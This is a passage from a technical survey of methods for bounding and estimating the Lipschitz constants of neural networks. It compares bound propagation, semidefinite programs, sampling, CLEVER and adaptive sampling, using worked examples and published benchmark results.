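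The valid versions can also be used in training. Pauli and colleagues alternate between fitting the data and enforcing the matrix condition, so that the network satisfies a chosen Lipschitz bound throughout. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (Yin and Lesage-Landry, 2026) starts from a trained network with one hidden layer and fixes its output weights and activation patterns on the data. Optimising the remaining weights is then a convex problem, and the result is never worse than the starting network on the combined measure of error and Lipschitz bound.

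### Bound propagation through the backward pass

Around a particular image, many neurons are certain to stay on or off, which a local method can use but LipSDP cannot. FastLip and its successor RecurJac propagate intervals through the gradient calculation. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the intervals with linear functions.

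Like LipMIP, the method first bounds every neuron's input over the region and then works backwards from the network's output. Let J be the derivative of the network's output with respect to a neuron's output, and let δ be the neuron's slope. If the neuron is undecided, δ can be anything from 0 to 1, and the method must bound the product p = J·δ.

Suppose earlier steps established that L ≤ J ≤ U, with L negative and U positive. RecurJac uses the interval L ≤ p ≤ U. For a given J, however, p lies between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0), which are themselves made of ReLUs. Replacing each with the straight line through its endpoints gives

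L·(U − J)/(U − L) ≤ p ≤ U·(J − L)/(U − L).

For L = −1 and U = 1, these bounds are (J − 1)/2 and (J + 1)/2. They are 1 apart for every J, which is half the width of the interval [L, U]. In general, the gap averaged over J is half the interval's width. Shi and colleagues prove that no other linear bounds are as tight at any J strictly between L and U.

The larger benefit is that the linear bounds preserve the dependence of p on J. A later step may need J − p, for example in a network with residual connections. This difference equals J·(1 − δ), so it lies between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic treats J and p as unrelated and gives the range −2 to 2. The linear lower bound on p gives J − p ≤ (J + 1)/2 ≤ 1, which is the true maximum.

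When the bound is still too loose, the method splits on an undecided neuron, as LipBaB does. It chooses the neuron for which the gap between the linear bounds matters most. On the running network, with the l∞ norm and the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the calculation goes as follows:

1. With all three neurons undecided, the gradient's first entry lies in [−1, 2] and its second in [−1, 1], so the bound is 3.
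2. Split on neuron 3. If it is on, both entries lie in [−1, 1] and the bound is 2. If it is off, the bound is still 3.
3. Split the second part on neuron 1. If neuron 1 is on, the entries are 1 + u2 and 1 − u2. Neither is negative, so their sizes add up to 2 whatever u2 is. If neuron 1 is off, the entries are u2 and −u2, and their sizes add up to at most 2.

Two splits therefore give the exact constant. With neuron 1 on and neuron 2 still undecided, adding the separate intervals for 1 + u2 and 1 − u2 would have given a bound of 3, which is too large because the two terms cannot both be at their largest.

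| Bound for the running network, l∞ norm | What it assumes about a slope u | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact constant | only patterns that occur | 2 |
| Moment hierarchy, second level | 0 or 1, matching the sign of z | 2 |
| Shor and HR-2 | the same, with weaker conditions | 2.41 |
| LipSDP, multiplied by √2 | between 0 and 1 | 2.83 |
| Bound propagation, no splitting | between 0 and 1 if undecided | 3 |
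| Bound propagation, two splits | the same, with fewer undecided | 2 |
| Layer product | size at most 1 | 6 |

The order of the bounds would change for other networks and regions. On a small square around (4, 1), bound propagation finds that every neuron is on and returns the exact value, 1, while LipSDP still returns 2.83.

### Results on larger networks

Shi and colleagues first tested small networks with 16 inputs. On a fully connected network with 32 neurons in each hidden layer, the exact Lipschitz constant was 12.13. Bound propagation without splitting gave an upper bound of 12.28, RecurJac gave 12.38, and LipSDP, converted from the l2 norm, gave 21.49. With 128 neurons per layer, LipMIP's best upper bound after 1,000 seconds was 457, far worse than the layer product of 49. Bound propagation gave 35.7 in about seven seconds, and 28.7 after a minute of splitting.

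They then computed average constants around the first 100 test images of three standard datasets. The names of the convolutional networks give the number of convolutional (C) and fully connected (F) layers.

| Network | Layer product | RecurJac | Shi, no splitting | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST, 2C2F | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2C2F | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
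| CIFAR-10, 4C2F | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, 2C2F | 1,512,185 | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
| TinyImageNet, 4C2F | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

A minute of splitting lowered the first figure from 688 to 397 but barely changed the second. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, the new bound is about 350 times smaller than the layer product but is still too large to certify anything useful. With a constant of a million, a gap of 10 between the top two scores gives a certified radius of about 0.000005, while the smallest possible change to a pixel in an ordinary image file is about 0.004. Without exact values or lower bounds for these networks, we cannot tell how far the bound of a million overestimates the true Lipschitz constant.

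The method bounds each entry of the gradient as well as its norm, so it can sometimes prove that a network's output rises with a given feature. This holds if the derivative with respect to that feature is positive over the feature's whole range. Shi and colleagues tested this on a network trained to predict from census data whether a person has a high income. They proved that the prediction rises with weekly working hours for 98 of 100 people, with education for 58 and with age for 40. With RecurJac's looser bounds, the counts were 95, 55 and 32.

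### Scaling semidefinite bounds

Fazlyab and colleagues' running times show where LipSDP becomes expensive.

| Hidden layers | Neurons in total | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 5 s | 3 s |
| 1 | 3,000 | 735 s | 473 s |
| 100 | 10,000 | 136 s | 40 s |
| 500 | 50,000 | 708 s | 216 s |

Widening a single layer sixfold made LipSDP-Neuron about 140 times slower. It ran relatively quickly on the deep networks because Fazlyab and colleagues split them into groups of five layers, bounded each group separately and multiplied the bounds. Multiplying them brings back some of the looseness of the layer product.

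*ECLipsE* (2024) deals with depth without multiplying separate bounds. In LipSDP's matrix for a deep network, each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so we can eliminate the layers one at a time. Let Wᵢ be the weights of layer i and Λᵢ the diagonal matrix of its multipliers. Start with X₀ = I and compute

Xᵢ = 2Λᵢ − Λᵢ·Wᵢ·Xᵢ₋₁⁻¹·Wᵢᵀ·Λᵢ

for each hidden layer in turn, choosing Λᵢ so that Xᵢ has only positive eigenvalues. If V is the output layer's weight matrix and X comes from the last hidden layer, the squared Lipschitz bound is the largest eigenvalue of V·X⁻¹·Vᵀ. After computing Xᵢ, we can discard everything before it, so the memory required depends on the width of the layers and not on their number.

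The drawback is that we must choose each layer's multipliers without using the later layers. In the running network, suppose all three neurons share a multiplier λ. One reasonable rule maximises the smallest eigenvalue of X, which gives λ = 1/3 and a bound of √5 ≈ 2.24. The best choice, λ = 1/2, gives a bound of 2, but finding it requires the output weights.

ECLipsE comes in two versions. The first solves a small semidefinite program for each layer, while the second, ECLipsE-Fast, solves none. Its developers report that ECLipsE is much faster than earlier methods and gives comparable bounds. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), the running time of ECLipsE-Fast hardly depends on depth, but its bounds are usually looser than those of the first version. Several later variants tighten these bounds while still avoiding semidefinite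 programs. Another approach rewrites LipSDP in a form that gradient-based methods can solve, which takes much less memory than a standard semidefinite solver.

Width remains the harder problem. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) found that no existing way of speeding up these methods worked for networks that are both deep and wide. ECLipsE can handle a convolutional layer only by rewriting it as a fully connected one. With 16 filters on a 32-by-32 image, such a layer has 16,384 outputs, and a single 16,384-by-16,384 matrix Xᵢ takes up about two gigabytes in 64-bit arithmetic. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still rated methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than the layer product.

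## Lower bounds by sampling derivatives

A lower bound on a network's Lipschitz constant limits how much an upper bound can overestimate it. Shi and colleagues, for example, give an upper bound of about a million for a CIFAR-10 network. The standard way to get a lower bound is to draw N inputs at random from the region, compute the derivative at each by backpropagation and take the largest norm.

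Because backpropagation is correct at almost every input of a ReLU network, the result is at most L with probability one, and it converges to L as N grows. In the running network, the pieces with gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) cover a quarter of the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The probability that ten draws all miss these pieces is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Otherwise, the result is exactly the l2 constant, √2.

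An input exactly on a kink can invalidate the bound, as when PyTorch returns 2 for the slope of the identity. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, notes that the probability of drawing such an input is zero in theory and very small in floating-point arithmetic, and that a program could easily guard against it. One safeguard is to compare the outputs at two nearby inputs, because the slope between any two inputs is a lower bound on L, even if one of them lies on a kink.

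### Steep pieces with little volume

If the steepest piece fills a fraction p of the region, all N draws miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about e^(−pN) for small p. A 95% chance of hitting it requires about 3/p draws.

Replacing ReLU(x1) with ReLU(x1 − ε) in the running network creates a triangle of area ε² with gradient (2, 0). The square has area 4, so each draw lands in the triangle with probability p = ε²/4. For ε = 0.01, 100,000 draws find the triangle with probability 92%. For ε = 0.001, that probability falls to 2.5%. A run that misses the triangle returns √2 with no indication of the error.

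Kuang and colleagues give a construction that makes the missed slope far larger. Let y be the output of an earlier neuron, and let

z = 1,000,000·ReLU(b − a − ReLU(y − a)), with a < b.

As y increases, z is constant until y = a, falls with slope −1,000,000 until y = b, and is zero afterwards. Moving b closer to a makes the ramp as narrow as we like without changing its slope.

When a network has many inputs, a steep region can be wide in every direction and still fill almost none of the domain. In 784 dimensions, a cube 99% as wide as the domain fills only 0.04% of it, and a cube half as wide as the domain fills about one part in 10²³⁶.

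The problem also occurs in random networks. For wide random networks without biases, the gradient at one random input gives a value close to the Lipschitz constant in the l2 and l∞ norms, but Dirksen and colleagues found that this fails for the l1 norm. The l1 constant is the largest absolute entry of any gradient. At a typical input, the gradient resembles a list of independent Gaussian numbers, and with 3,072 input coordinates its largest entry is around 4. The true constant is of order √3072 ≈ 55. So at some inputs a single coordinate accounts for a substantial share of the gradient's length, but random sampling is very unlikely to find them.

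N draws limit the volume of the part of the region where the derivative is larger than the reported maximum. After 100,000 draws, we can be 95% confident that this part makes up at most 0.003% of the region, but the Lipschitz constant may depend entirely on it.

### CLEVER

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tried to correct the shortfall by extrapolating beyond the largest sampled gradient norm. Their method, CLEVER, draws 500 batches of 1,024 points from a ball around an image and keeps the largest gradient norm in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and uses the distribution's finite upper endpoint as its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score is the classifier's margin divided by this estimate, which gives an estimated radius within which no adversarial example exists.

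The justification is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. If the maximum of many independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families, and the reverse Weibull is the one with a finite upper end. Strictly, the theorem does not apply to ReLU networks. Their gradient norms take only finitely many values, so with enough draws the maximum equals L and no limiting curve exists. For nearly all the images tested, a standard statistical test did not reject the reverse Weibull fit. But the test only checks the fit against the observed maxima, and the method extrapolates beyond them.

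G. R. Wood and B. P. Zhang had fitted the same distribution in 1996, using slopes between pairs of points on a line. This works badly for images, because the slope along a random direction in 784 dimensions is typically only about 1/28 of the gradient's length. On one MNIST network, Weng and colleagues obtained an average l2 radius of 8.0 from the slope method, although attacks succeeded at an average distance of 2.6.

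CLEVER could handle large ImageNet classifiers that exact methods could not, and its scores were usually smaller than the distances at which attacks succeeded. This held for more than 96% of the images tested on ResNet-50 and MobileNet, and for more than 75% on Inception-v3. In the remaining cases the score is provably wrong, because an adversarial example exists within the radius it gives as safe. On one small CIFAR-10 network, with the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.599, while the average length of a successful attack was only 0.262.

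Comparisons with exact or guaranteed values are also mixed. In Jordan and Dimakis's experiment on handwritten digits, CLEVER used 512,000 gradients per estimate but was only slightly more accurate than plain sampling with 1,000. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) found that CLEVER's estimates were on average only about 1% below those of a guaranteed method. But when a network with 3,000 neurons was tracked through training, CLEVER returned about 127 at one epoch, which the guaranteed method showed to be wrong, and less than 4 at all the others.

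### The gradient-masking dispute

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Gradient masking is any change to a classifier that makes its gradients uninformative without making it more robust. Goodfellow's example rounds each input up to the nearest multiple of 1/255 before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Rounding hardly alters an image, but the resulting classifier is flat almost everywhere. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, and CLEVER scores the classifier as if it were constant and therefore perfectly robust.

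A function with jumps is not Lipschitz, so CLEVER's theory does not cover this example. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps fill a share δ of each step, their slope is 1/δ. Reducing δ raises the true Lipschitz constant and lowers the chance that any sample lands on a ramp.

Goodfellow also argued that finite precision causes the same problem by accident. On a computer, every function that isn't constant changes in jumps, and a saturated sigmoid unit can have a gradient that rounds to zero. A user who sees a good CLEVER score therefore cannot tell whether the network is robust or its gradients have rounded to zero.

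Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is meant for designers who know how their own network processes its input. Such a designer can treat the derivative of the rounding step as 1 during backpropagation, since the step's output is close to its input. They also noted that CLEVER uses the raw class scores, which avoids saturation in the final layer, and computes gradients by backpropagation instead of finite differences.

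They tested the idea on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier with two masking steps, one reducing each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 and the other applying JPEG compression. With the runner-up class as the target, the average score fell from 0.142 to 0.102 with the colour reduction and to 0.115 with JPEG compression, so masking no longer inflated the scores.

This answers the objection for masks the designer knows about. But the substituted derivative is not the derivative of the combined function, so its norm is neither a lower bound on that function's Lipschitz constant nor a sound estimate of it. The substitution also needs a separate layer to replace, and there is none when a network builds the same ramps out of ordinary ReLUs, as in Kuang and colleagues' example. Goodfellow's main point, that a finite sample cannot rule out steep regions containing none of its points, still holds.

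### Adaptive sampling

Nazarov and colleagues try to sample where a draw is most likely to raise the maximum. They first divided the region into a grid and sampled each cell equally, but the number of cells did not clearly affect accuracy. Splitting each input's range in two would also produce 2⁷⁸⁴ cells for an MNIST image.

Their main algorithm starts with the whole region and divides it gradually. At step t, it draws from the subregion with the highest score

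M + c·σ·√(ln(t + 1)/n).

Here M is the largest norm found in the subregion so far, n is the number of draws there, σ measures how much the norms vary, and c is a constant chosen by the user. The second term raises the score of subregions with few draws or widely varying norms. It comes from upper-confidence-bound rules for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. A subregion's score is infinite until it has more than ten draws, so each new subregion gets an initial sample.

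At steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the algorithm halves the highest-scoring subregion along its longest side. The factor of 2 is adjustable. On synthetic problems with 60,000 draws, the algorithm gave better estimates than uniform or grid sampling.

Because the intervals between splits grow, the method produces few subregions, which limits it when there are many inputs. With a growth factor of 2, 100,000 draws allow 16 splits. For an MNIST image, these divide at most 16 of the 784 coordinates and leave the rest at full width.

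With the score as Nazarov and colleagues define it, the estimate can fail to converge to L, although they argue that it converges because every point always has a chance of being drawn. Suppose a function of one input has slope 1 on the right half of an interval and slope 0 on the left half, apart from one narrow steep ramp. If the first 11 draws from the left half all miss the ramp, then M and σ are both 0 there, and so is the score. The right half always scores at least 1, so the algorithm never samples the left half again. Reserving a fixed share of the draws for uniform sampling would restore convergence.

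They list convergence rates as an open problem and warn that a poor choice of c can leave the steepest subregion unexplored for a long time.

### The MNIST comparison

The table gives their results for networks trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. Each value is the best of five runs, the highest for sampling and the lowest for LipSDP.

| Hidden layers | LipMIP | LipSDP | Uniform sampling | Adaptive sampling |
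|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.09 (exact) | 100.77 (+31%) | 77.08 (−0.007%) | 77.08 (−0.007%) |
| 8, 8 | 79.25 (exact) | 104.73 (+32%) | 79.02 (−0.3%) | 79.02 (−0.3%) |
| 20, 20 | 349.67 (exact) | 479.54 (+37%) | 277.22 (−20.7%) | 290.13 (−17.0%) |
| 8, 8, 8 | 114.48 (stopped at 120 s) | 125.98 | 89.87 | 89.87 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 519.66 (stopped at 300 s) | 429.07 | 94.15 | 94.15 |

Sampling was almost exact on the two smallest networks. On the third, its estimate was well below the exact value even with 150,000 draws, while LipMIP found the exact value in six seconds. The third network was also the only one where adaptive sampling beat uniform sampling, but adaptive sampling took 45 seconds and uniform sampling took 12. Uniform sampling could have drawn nearly four times as many points in the same time.

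For the deepest network, LipSDP's bound is at most 356% too high, not at least 356% too high as Nazarov and colleagues state. The percentage compares LipSDP's upper bound of 429 with the lower bound of 94 found by sampling, so it would be LipSDP's error only if the true constant were 94. If the true constant were 429, LipSDP would be exact and sampling would be 78% too low. The smaller networks don't show which bound is closer, because neither method had an error nearly that large on them.

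LipMIP was stopped early on the network with three hidden layers, and its value there is presumably an upper bound, as in Jordan and Dimakis's version of the method. If so, the true constant lies between 89.87 and 114.48, and LipSDP's value is between 10% and 40% too high.

These ranges are valid only if all the methods measured the same quantity. Nazarov and colleagues sampled the same combination of the network's outputs that LipMIP analyses. They follow Jordan and Dimakis's benchmark, which uses the l∞ norm on inputs and, for the digits, l∞ balls of radius 0.1. But they do not state the input region for the table, or whether they multiplied LipSDP's l2 bound by √784 = 28 to convert it to the l∞ norm. LipSDP's bound is also global, so part of any gap may come from comparing it with a local constant.

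Judging by the numbers, they appear to have converted the bound. If so, the conversion may account for much of LipSDP's error on the first three networks. For a gradient with 784 independent Gaussian entries, multiplying the l2 norm by 28 overestimates the l1 norm by about 25%.

The version of LipSDP also matters. Jordan and Dimakis used LipSDP-Network, which Pauli and colleagues showed to be invalid, and Nazarov and colleagues do not say which version they used. If they also used LipSDP-Network, 429 is not a guaranteed upper bound for the deepest network, and LipMIP's 520 is the only guaranteed bound left.

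In a separate test on untrained networks with 64 neurons per layer, adaptive sampling with 50,000 draws finished within a minute for up to 11 hidden layers, compared with nine for LipSDP and three for LipMIP. Sampling can always finish in time because the user chooses the number of draws, so this test measures speed, not accuracy.

### Using sampled values

A sampled estimate of L cannot certify a prediction, because underestimating L makes the certified radius too large. On the network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the adaptive estimate would make the radius about 21% too large.

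Sampled values are more useful alongside upper bounds, because if the two are close, both are close to L. Splittgerber uses both in an exact algorithm that extends LipBaB to other piecewise linear operations, including max-pooling and GroupSort. Instead of starting with a lower bound of zero, as LipBaB does, Splittgerber starts with the largest derivative norm at a few random points, so the search can discard any part of the region whose upper bound is smaller. If the search is stopped early, it still gives an interval guaranteed to contain L.

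Researchers also use sampling to compare models that are too large for other methods. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) uses it to compare the smoothness of language models whose weights have been compressed to very few bits. The paper uses the sampled value instead of the layer product, which it describes as too loose, but notes that sampling reflects gradients only at particular points. Such comparisons are reliable only if sampling underestimates the true constant by a similar proportion for each model. In the MNIST table, the shortfall ranges from 0.007% to 20.7%, so a modest difference between two sampled values may not reflect a difference between the true constants.

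We can also search for a steep region instead of waiting for a random draw to land in one. Luo and colleagues use Adam, the training algorithm, to adjust the input so that the gradient norm increases. They used this method to check their proofs that the Lipschitz constants of sigmoid and softmax are 1/4 and 1/2, where earlier papers had given 1 for both. The search gives only lower bounds, so it cannot prove such values, but it can show that a claimed constant is too small.

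The method is stated for twice-differentiable networks and fails if applied directly to ReLU networks. The gradient norm of a ReLU network is constant on each linear piece, so its derivative there is zero and gives the search no direction. In the running network, a search starting from (4, 1) would never move. One remedy is to replace ReLU with softplus during the search and then compute the original network's derivative at the point found. If that point is not on a kink, the norm of the derivative is a valid lower bound, regardless of how the search reached the point.
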